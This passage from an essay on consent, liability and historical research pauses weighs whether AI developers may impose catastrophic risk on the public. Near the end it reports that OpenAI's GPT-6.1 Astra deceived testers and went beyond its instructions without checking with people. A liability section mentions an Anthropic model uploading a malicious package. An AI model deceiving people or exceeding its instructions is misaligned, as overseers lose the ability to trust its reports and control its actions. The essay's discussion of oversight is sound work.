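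But a company cannot get informed consent from eight billion people the way a doctor gets it from a patient. If each person has a veto, one refusal stops the project. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 1 in 3,000. No railway or power grid could have been built under that rule. If people have no veto, Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent, because the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted by Häggström).

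Hansson also objects that developers often cannot tell in advance whom a project will affect, so they do not know whom to ask for consent. Another of Hansson's objections is that a request for consent presents people with a finished plan, when they might have preferred a different one. The people of Bikini could agree or refuse to leave, but nobody invited them to discuss whether or where to test the bombs.

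A defender of consent could reply that the veto should apply only to projects that might kill everybody. There are few of these, so the veto wouldn't block railways, but it could still block some projects worth doing. Suppose an asteroid has a 10% chance of hitting the Earth, and engineers can reduce the chance to 1% by nudging it, although a nudge that went wrong could itself cause an impact. If the nudge required unanimous consent, one person's refusal could leave everyone else facing the 10% risk.

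Informed consent remains a good rule where each person can refuse individually. A company can ask its employees and customers for consent, and a carmaker can ask volunteers before they ride in an experimental vehicle, but it cannot as easily ask the pedestrians near that vehicle.

### Consent without a veto

The philosopher Jukka Varelius thinks a group can consent collectively without every member having a veto over every decision. He thinks people should sometimes have a veto, but that otherwise each person's power over a decision should depend on how much they have at stake. He would not let a landowner block the use of a plot that means nothing to her if other people could survive only by using it.

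Giving people more say when they have more at stake is an attractive way to decide about a chemical plant, because the people next door would have more power than people fifty miles away. It is less helpful when the possible harm is extinction, since everyone's life is at stake. A patient with terminal cancer also has a life at stake in development going ahead, if AI could find a cure in time. Somebody would have to compare these interests before anyone could vote, and most of the disagreement is about how to compare them.

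Wong, in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, considers a similar problem. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody could opt out of the results, and Häggström regards it as perhaps the closest analogy to superhuman AI. Wong examines three kinds of consent:

- *Explicit consent* is what patients give. It counts only if people understand what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse, and neither is likely when scientists are themselves unsure of the effects and nobody can leave the planet.
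- *Implied consent* is an inference from what people accept elsewhere. If they drive cars, perhaps they accept other technologies that are about as dangerous.
- *Hypothetical consent* is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, such as being rational and choosing fairly.

Implied consent is the kind of consent that developers can most easily abuse. It assumes that experts can measure two dangers on the same scale, and that people who accept a risk in one part of life would accept an equal risk in another. It also lets experts declare what the public has agreed to without asking. A person who uses a chatbot to write letters has not agreed to risk human extinction, particularly if the company would continue without her as a customer.

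The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that hypothetical consent does not bind anyone. If reasonable people would accept a project because it is fair, its fairness justifies it and the imaginary agreement adds nothing. Wong also doubts that people with very different ideas of a good life could agree on the conditions for the hypothetical choice. Superintelligence would raise that difficulty too, because people disagree about whether they want the world it might create.

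Wong argues that the choice among the three kinds of consent depends on what sort of democracy one believes in. Someone who thinks citizens should deliberate on important decisions themselves will want explicit consent, while someone who trusts elected representatives may accept hypothetical consent to the institutions. Critics of geoengineering are therefore too quick to call it undemocratic just because people cannot decide on it directly.

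Some philosophers think an emergency can override a refusal. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that consent is "not absolute" even for solar geoengineering, which critics say requires permission from states and their citizens. That seems right if a government faces a disaster and has no safer remedy. An AI developer could make the same argument by pointing to the people who die of disease every day, but the developer would have to show that medicine could not save many of them by safer means.

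### Society as the test subject

If consent cannot fully protect people from the risks of new technology, other safeguards may help. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) asks why regulators would have required a decade of trials for a new cancer drug but let Apple launch the iPhone without comparable trials, although smartphones changed far more people's lives. Van de Poel proposes judging both by the same principles, since a new technology is in effect an experiment on society.

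He takes four principles from medical ethics and derives sixteen conditions from them.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Learn what you can by other means first; monitor the results; be able and willing to stop; contain the risks; scale up gradually; avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience |
| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; settle who is responsible for what |
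| Respect autonomy | Inform people; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Be just | Protect vulnerable people, or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or, if that is impossible, compensate for it |

The conditions about autonomy replace individual consent with a collective decision. A majority could use such a decision to sacrifice a few people, as the world arguably did to the people of Bikini. Van de Poel therefore adds the right to withdraw and the conditions about justice. Medical ethics developed in a similar order. Van de Poel found no specific rules about justice in the Nuremberg Code, which judges drew up after the trial of Nazi doctors, but several in later codes.

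Frontier developers at least partly meet some of the conditions. They test models before release, monitor how people use them, and can withdraw models they host. They do much worse at respecting people's autonomy. No democratic body has approved the attempt to build superintelligence. People can stop using a chatbot, but they cannot withdraw from an economy that employers have reorganised around AI.

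Van de Poel treats each of the sixteen conditions as a duty that a stronger moral reason can override, and he gives no weights. A developer could therefore admit to breaking several and say that the benefits were worth it. But the developer would have to defend each breach separately, and a large expected benefit does not explain, for example, why nobody asked for approval.

### Asking the public

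Häggström accepts that companies cannot get everyone's individual consent, but he wants them to get collective consent. He argues that even success would transform every part of society, so going ahead without clear democratic agreement seems an injustice against everyone. He calls for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on superintelligence that would end only with both scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The statement appeared on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, said that nobody building these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK" (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a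 Prohibition*, 2026).

The second condition goes further than some of the signatories suggest. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, but that covers only the first condition. Under the second, the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, perhaps because people did not want to live with one. It is reasonable to let them refuse. But the statement does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority is needed, or who would count the votes. Its website lists 71,390 signatures, about one for every 110,000 people in the world. These show that many people object, but not how many would agree to a superintelligence.

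Opinion polls give a better idea, at least for the United States. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults, and the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports one of 2,000. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report the latest, by the AP-NORC research centre, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

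| Poll | Date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | July–August 2025 | Do you support or oppose a temporary pause on AI systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks" until regulations are stronger? | 67% in favour, 16% opposed, 17% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | Should there be an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe? (paraphrase) | Just under two-thirds in favour |
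| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | Published October 2026 | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? (answer options) | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll also said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

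The wording of the questions affects what one can conclude. Verasight told people that "some experts" had proposed a pause, but did not mention any drawbacks, such as delayed medicines or China taking the lead. Mentioning them might have lowered support. AP-NORC asked about speed without proposing a remedy, and people who answered "too fast" may have been thinking of their jobs rather than extinction. In a March survey by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% eleven months earlier. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that people saw both risks and benefits.

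Campaigners also overstate their case. Only 5% of people in the Future of Life Institute's poll supported the present unregulated development, and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". But some of that 95% might be happy with a race under light rules, and others may have had no opinion. The institute also commissioned the poll while it was organising the campaign, although the poll's figure for support for a pause is close to Verasight's.

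These polls still count against the claim that the public has quietly accepted the present pace. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. His election entitles him to decide this on a representative view of democracy, but not on a participatory one. Voters who want to overrule him have no obvious way to do so, because few of them think either party handles AI better than the other.

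Americans, who are about 4% of humanity, cannot agree to AI's risks on behalf of everyone else. A 2023 Ipsos survey in 31 countries, which Jecker and colleagues cite, found that 54% of people thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 52% felt nervous about them. People were most nervous in mainly English-speaking countries and least nervous in Japan, South Korea and eastern Europe. Developers might therefore get more support in a worldwide vote than in an American one.

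### Harms that have already happened

The people AI is already harming did not agree to it either. Jecker and colleagues think that talk of extinction draws attention away from them, and give several examples of such harm. In one study, GPT-4 suggested different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or sex. Police forces have used racially biased systems to decide whom to watch, and courts have used them to decide sentences. A lawyer who relied on ChatGPT submitted a brief that cited invented cases, and paid a $5,000 fine. When *Nature* asked 1,600 scientists about AI in research in 2023, most of their concerns were about immediate harms such as entrenched bias and easier fraud.

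Van de Poel has a related worry about stories of "grey goo", an old scenario in which tiny self-copying robots consume the planet. He thinks these stories are thrilling but very unlikely, and that they distract regulators from more important problems.

Concern about extinction does not clearly crowd out concern about other harms. The Americans in the AP-NORC poll were about as keen for the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought that five kinds of risk had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical safeguards. The five included unemployment and inequality as well as weapons and dangerous capabilities. These findings suggest that many people worry about both, though they do not show how regulators divide their time. But the critics are right that someone imprisoned because of a biased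 system has a complaint now, and that the possibility of a much larger disaster does not weaken it.

AI does a great deal of good in software security, but the burden is badly distributed. Developers now use AI to look for flaws in other people's programs, many of which volunteers maintain without pay. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published in Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws listed as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. Maintainers had received reports of another 4,866, about 22 for every one fixed.

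The company that finds a flaw in a program can take credit at once. The program's maintainer has to check the report, write a fix and make sure the fix breaks nothing else. Until then, everyone who uses the program depends on the report staying secret. Releasing the fix also creates a danger, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack people who have not yet updated.

The search is probably still worthwhile. The flaws existed before anyone looked for them, and attackers can use AI to look too, so silence would not protect anyone for long. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. At that rate, about 68 of the 4,866 would lead to attacks, though a single attack can do a lot of damage. A fairer arrangement would keep the search but move more of the work to the company, which could pay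 maintainers, send a tested repair with each report, or report flaws no faster than maintainers can fix them.

### Making the risk-taker pay

Liability law is a more general way to return costs to the people who create them. Normally the victim of an accident must prove that somebody was careless. But for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, American courts apply strict liability, so the company pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The idea comes from an English case, *Rylands v Fletcher*, in which a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine. In 1868 the House of Lords made the mill owner pay, although he had not been careless himself.

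Under a common American legal test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Training frontier AI models plausibly meets the second condition, because very few companies do it. Whether it meets the first depends on how dangerous AI is, which is disputed. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should apply strict liability to some advanced AI development.

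Under strict liability, regulators need not know which precautions are best, because developers, who usually know more, have a reason to find out. But developers would pay for all the harm they cause even though they could not charge for all the good they do, so they might abandon some useful products. Victims may also find it hard to prove that a particular model caused their loss, especially if a criminal used it.

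A larger problem is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but since the company can lose at most $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would therefore have no financial reason to spend $20 billion on a precaution that removed the risk. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion either. Japanese law made the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant strictly liable, without limit, for the 2011 accident. The company could not afford the compensation, and the government had to support it with public money and take control of it.

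Victims also need a court that will hear them and a defendant that will pay. In 2001 a special tribunal awarded the people of Bikini $563 million for the damage to their atoll. The tribunal paid less than 1% of the award because the United States had given it far too little money, and American courts dismissed the islanders' claim for the rest. Compensation would be impossible after human extinction because no one would be left to sue or to pay.

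Weil proposes making companies pay before a catastrophe happens. If an AI did a small amount of harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for the larger risk. For the malicious package that one of Anthropic's models uploaded, the damages might depend partly on how much worse the incident could have been. This would give developers a reason to fear near misses as well as disasters. But the court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had not occurred, and expert witnesses would disagree widely about it.

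## When scientists and companies have held back

Liability would slow developers by making haste expensive. But many defenders of haste think nothing can slow a powerful technology for long, because someone who can build it and gain from it will do so. If they are right, critics who ask developers to wait are asking for the impossible. Biologists have tested this claim by holding back several times since 1974, and an AI company did so in 2026.

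### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus linked to cancer into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues who knew more about infection urged him to stop, and he called off the experiment in early 1972.

In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the recombinant DNA experiments that worried them most. Nobody had fallen ill, and their main reason for concern was that no one knew how the new organisms would behave. They had little precedent. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) identifies the closest as a 1940 agreement among physicists outside the Axis countries not to publish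 results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb.

The 1974 letter asking scientists to pause some recombinant DNA experiments had no legal force, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that the moratorium was "universally observed". Both helped organise this restraint, and they could speak only for scientists who worked in the open. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret programme that used modern genetics to develop biological weapons.

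In February 1975, 133 scientists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the moratorium. Some scientists feared that calling any experiment dangerous would turn the pause into a permanent ban, while others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists seemed not to take the danger seriously. Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when somebody proposed grading experiments by risk and matching the precautions to the grade. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most of the work go ahead under safeguards, with the strictest rules at first. A few experiments would have to wait because no existing laboratory could contain them safely enough.

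The pause ended in June 1976, after almost two years, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these recommendations. A colleague warned the NIH's director that the scientists were by then "close to mutiny". The guidelines were not law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium slowed progress only briefly. Scientists also had to pay for safer laboratories, and adapting Berg's cost tens of thousands of dollars.

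The fears proved largely unfounded. By 1995 scientists had done millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health, and most of the work needed no regulation. James Watson, who had signed the letter, wanted the moratorium lifted by the time of the conference. But nobody had the later evidence in 1974, so the pause may still have been sensible. It also had fairly minor drawbacks, because scientists had agreed from the start to relax the rules as they learned more.

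Critics at the time complained that the organisers discussed how to do the research safely, but not whether to do it at all or how to prevent its use in weapons. Berg and Singer say they left out the wider ethical questions deliberately, partly for lack of time. They also count it as a success that scientists avoided restrictive legislation. Scientists therefore had a selfish reason for restraint as well as a public-spirited one, which may help explain why so many cooperated.

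### Two pauses in influenza research

In 2011 two research teams reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Many scientists feared that an altered virus might escape from a laboratory, or that someone might use the published results to make one.

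In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They still believed it was safe and important, but were responding to a public outcry. They extended the pause, then ended it themselves in January 2013 (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes a complaint by Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher, that the people who wanted to do the experiments had decided when to resume them, without waiting for governments and funders.

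The following month, the NIH issued rules for funding this research. Epstein considers one of them the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. Under it, scientists should not create a virus that nature would be unlikely to produce, because the research would then be the only likely source of an outbreak.

The US government imposed the second pause. In 2014 federal laboratories admitted that they had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of these accidents involved viruses that scientists had made more dangerous, but they showed that even the country's best laboratories could be careless. That October the government stopped funding research likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The pause may have affected 18 NIH projects.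 According to an opinion piece in Scientific American, the United States was a major funder of such research but not the only one.

The Department of Health and Human Services ended the pause for its own projects in December 2017, after more than three years, by adopting a procedure for reviewing them. Two of the paused projects were reviewed in 2018 and approved after changes to reduce their risks and increase their benefits.

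The review may have missed a lot of research. Officials considered only four proposals in seven years, but in one survey 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did work that might create such viruses. Either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review, and Epstein finds neither explanation very reassuring.

### How many deaths to expect

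Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the funding pause with a calculation for work on a contagious and deadly flu virus:

1. American high-containment laboratories had reported 4 accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or roughly 0.2% per laboratory per year.
2. Models suggested a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak. The chance of causing a pandemic was therefore about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year.
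3. A flu pandemic infects 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion people, and this one might kill between 1% and 60% of those infected.

They concluded that each laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for every year it did the work. (The article puts the deaths in the mildest pandemic at 2 million. Its own inputs give about 17 million, which also fits the final figure better, so the 2 million is probably a slip.)

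Lipsitch and Inglesby say their estimate might be too high because most of this research takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, staff can be vaccinated, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. The estimate might also be too low because some countries have weaker safety standards and the calculation leaves out theft, deliberate misuse and every kind of harm except death.

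Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret studies, replied in 2015 that an escape from a laboratory like his should happen less than once in 33 billion years. He was right that an average for many laboratories may not apply to an unusually careful one. But his estimate is the kind that Ord and colleagues warn about, because the chance that he had overlooked something was far greater than one in 33 billion.

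A later analysis by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which the government commissioned during the pause, produced an estimate between the two. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the chance of an accident anywhere in such American research causing a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Gryphon also estimated that an escaped natural flu virus could kill 4 million to 80 million people. Multiplying these figures gives 80 to 80,000 expected deaths a year from all such research in the country, though an enhanced virus might be deadlier than a natural one.

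Other defenders of the research, in a group called Scientists for Science, objected that nobody can accurately weigh the benefits of research in advance, because its results are often unexpected. Lipsitch and Inglesby have a good answer, which is that spending the money on other flu research would also produce unexpected results, usually with much less danger. They also doubted the main practical benefit, helping scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature, because nobody had ever identified a pandemic flu strain before its pandemic began.

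By Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate, stopping one laboratory for three years would prevent 6,000 expected deaths, which is easily worth delaying a few projects. By Fouchier's estimate, it would prevent almost none. The government stopped funding the research without having to settle this disagreement first.

### American policy since 2025

A broader set of American rules was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In his order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), he accused the previous administration of too little oversight and suspended federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, experiments that make a biological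 agent more harmful.

Officials missed the deadline by almost a year. They released the new policy on 28 July 2026, according to the NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires an independent body to review projects that come close to that category. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

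Unlike the earlier pause, which was meant to last only while officials wrote rules, this ban has no end date, though officials must review it at least every four years. It is less absolute than it sounds. Under a footnote, reviewers are to weigh possible harm against any contribution to medicines and vaccines, so scientists will still argue over which research counts as dangerous.

A funder can stop a technology only while its developers depend on the funder's money, and this ban, like its predecessors, does not stop privately funded research. The government only "strongly" encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar safeguards, and accepts that it would need further legislation to stop all such work.

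### He Jiankui's edited babies

Scientists had also agreed not to edit the genes of human embryos that would become babies, since the children would pass any mistakes on to their descendants. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that going ahead would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus that the use was appropriate. David Baltimore, who had also helped to organise Asilomar, led the group.

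In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He said he wanted to protect them from HIV, which their father carried. But doctors already had a safe way to prevent a father from infecting his children, so the girls faced unknown risks for very little benefit. A third gene-edited child was born the following year. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that He had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison.

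He Jiankui's experiment shows how weak a shared norm can be. Nearly everyone in the field agreed with the norm, but one ambitious scientist could break it because editing embryos needs only a small team and a fertility clinic. He also worked largely in secret. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some objected privately, but none spoke out publicly. Baltimore called the episode a failure of scientific self-regulation and blamed a lack of transparency.

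The norm survived, however. In 2019 Berg joined other prominent scientists in calling for a formal worldwide moratorium. When a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to edit embryos too, the Russian health ministry called his plan premature. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. No other scientist announced a birth from an edited embryo in the years after He's conviction. Companies may test the norm harder than individual scientists have. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

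### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands, and living things consistently use only one of them. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such a bacterium, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe.

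The warning was persuasive partly because some of its signatories had been working towards mirror life. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her research on a mirror cell. The signatories thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so they relied on reasoning about immunity and ecology rather than experience with the organism. Other scientists questioned how likely the worst outcomes were and worried that limits might spread to harmless work. The signatories tried to prevent this by exempting individual mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

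Conferences in Paris and Manchester discussed the warning in 2025, and the American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for research that creates mirror organisms. The pause has no end date, and so far scientists have given up little more than a few research projects. They stopped well before anyone could build the organism or had a business that depended on it. They also partly avoided Collingridge's dilemma, because they could foresee the danger while the technology was still easy to abandon. But the agreement has not faced a serious test, and it may be harder to keep once a mirror bacterium is one year of work away instead of ten.

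### OpenAI's shelved model

All these scientists held back research that earned little or no money at the time. OpenAI had much more to lose. It released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the new model to be much better, especially at working without human help.

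On 28 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to work on its own. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it had shown high levels of deception in tests and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking with them.

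OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a new flagship. They could keep using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. That month, the company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

The decision is good evidence against the claim that competition makes any delay impossible. OpenAI gave up a finished product despite fierce competition, without requiring its rivals to promise the same. But it held back only one model and kept developing better ones, which is more like a carmaker cancelling a faulty car than scientists abandoning a line of research. Cancelling a release also does not remove the danger inside the company, where staff can still run the model. Jain said that development had to be safe there too.

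It is also hard to know how much OpenAI sacrificed. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions might have sold badly or caused expensive accidents, so the company may have had sound commercial reasons to cancel it. A stronger test of restraint would be whether a company cancels a model that customers want and that is dangerous mainly to other people.

### When restraint has held

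The cases differ in ways that help to explain why some pauses held better than others.

| Case | Who had to hold back | Commercial value at the time | Visibility of the work | Agreement on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Scientists in many countries, with one main funder in the US | Small, but expected to grow | Fairly high, through journals and meetings | Most agreed that it was unknown |
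| Influenza, 2012–13 and 2014–17 | 39 researchers, then projects with US funding | Small | Fairly high, through journals and grant applications | Sharply divided |
| Edited babies, 2018 | Anyone with the skills and a fertility clinic | Modest | Low until He's announcement | Nearly all agreed that it was too early |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | A few laboratories | Small for organisms, larger for molecules | Fairly high so far | Broad, with some doubters |
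| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | One company | Very large | Low until a newspaper report | OpenAI judged its own model unsafe to release |

Restraint has held best where somebody could notice a breach and do something about it. Agreement about the danger is neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. Flu researchers disagreed bitterly, but many of them depended on the same government for money, so that government could pause their work for three years. Almost everyone agreed about the danger of embryo editing, but nobody was checking, and He Jiankui went ahead with it.

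Pauses have also been easier to accept when they were narrow and had clear conditions for ending. People who might have refused to give up their research permanently were willing to wait for rules. The recombinant DNA moratorium covered particular experiments and was meant to last until scientists had assessed the hazards and written safety guidelines. The 2014 funding pause was meant to last until the government adopted a new policy.

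Frontier AI resembles the successful cases in that only a few companies can build the most capable models, but it is harder to restrain in other ways. Chinese developers are only months behind, experts disagree about the danger, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence. No single funder can stop the work as the NIH could, although governments might gain similar power by controlling the supply of advanced chips, as the treaty drafters propose. Outside evaluators with real access would make the work more visible but could not stop it.

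### The objection from commercial value

Sceptics can point out that nearly all the successful restraint concerned work that hardly anyone was making money from. Even recombinant DNA research, which later gave rise to a huge industry, was paused before there was an industry to resist. Stanford applied for its first patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Genentech, the company that made it commercially famous, opened in April 1976, two months before the guidelines ended the pause. An AI company with shareholders, customers and data centres to pay for is in a very different position.

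The objection is strong, but it does not show that powerful technology cannot be slowed. Between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, although seed companies wanted to sell them and farmers in the Americas were planting them widely. The delay did not keep the crops off the world market, and the World Trade Organization later ruled against it, but it shows that governments can hold back a profitable technology within their own borders for years. National limits may be enough for a crop, which a country can keep out of its own fields, but they cannot protect a country from a pandemic or a rogue AI that starts in a laboratory abroad.

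The historical evidence is also weak because famous pauses are easier to find than secret breaches. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Other parties to the treaty confirmed this only about twenty years later. Cases of scientists publicly holding back therefore provide little evidence about people who were never going to do so.

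### The cost of waiting

Some pauses have also delayed useful work. The 2014 funding pause initially covered projects to develop mice for studying MERS, which was killing about a third of known patients. Officials had defined the restricted research too broadly, and they soon exempted some of these projects. The rule also let agency heads approve research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. This safeguard was useful, but it did not cover valuable research that was not urgent.

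The recombinant DNA moratorium probably delayed some medicines too, but by less than the two years it lasted. Berg and Singer recall that the first products took longer than scientists had predicted because the experiments were harder than they looked, and a pause matters less when other problems would have held up the work anyway. AI developers, by contrast, already have useful products and improve them every few months, so a long general pause would deprive the public of more. Suspending one untrustworthy model for a month or so would deprive the public of far less.
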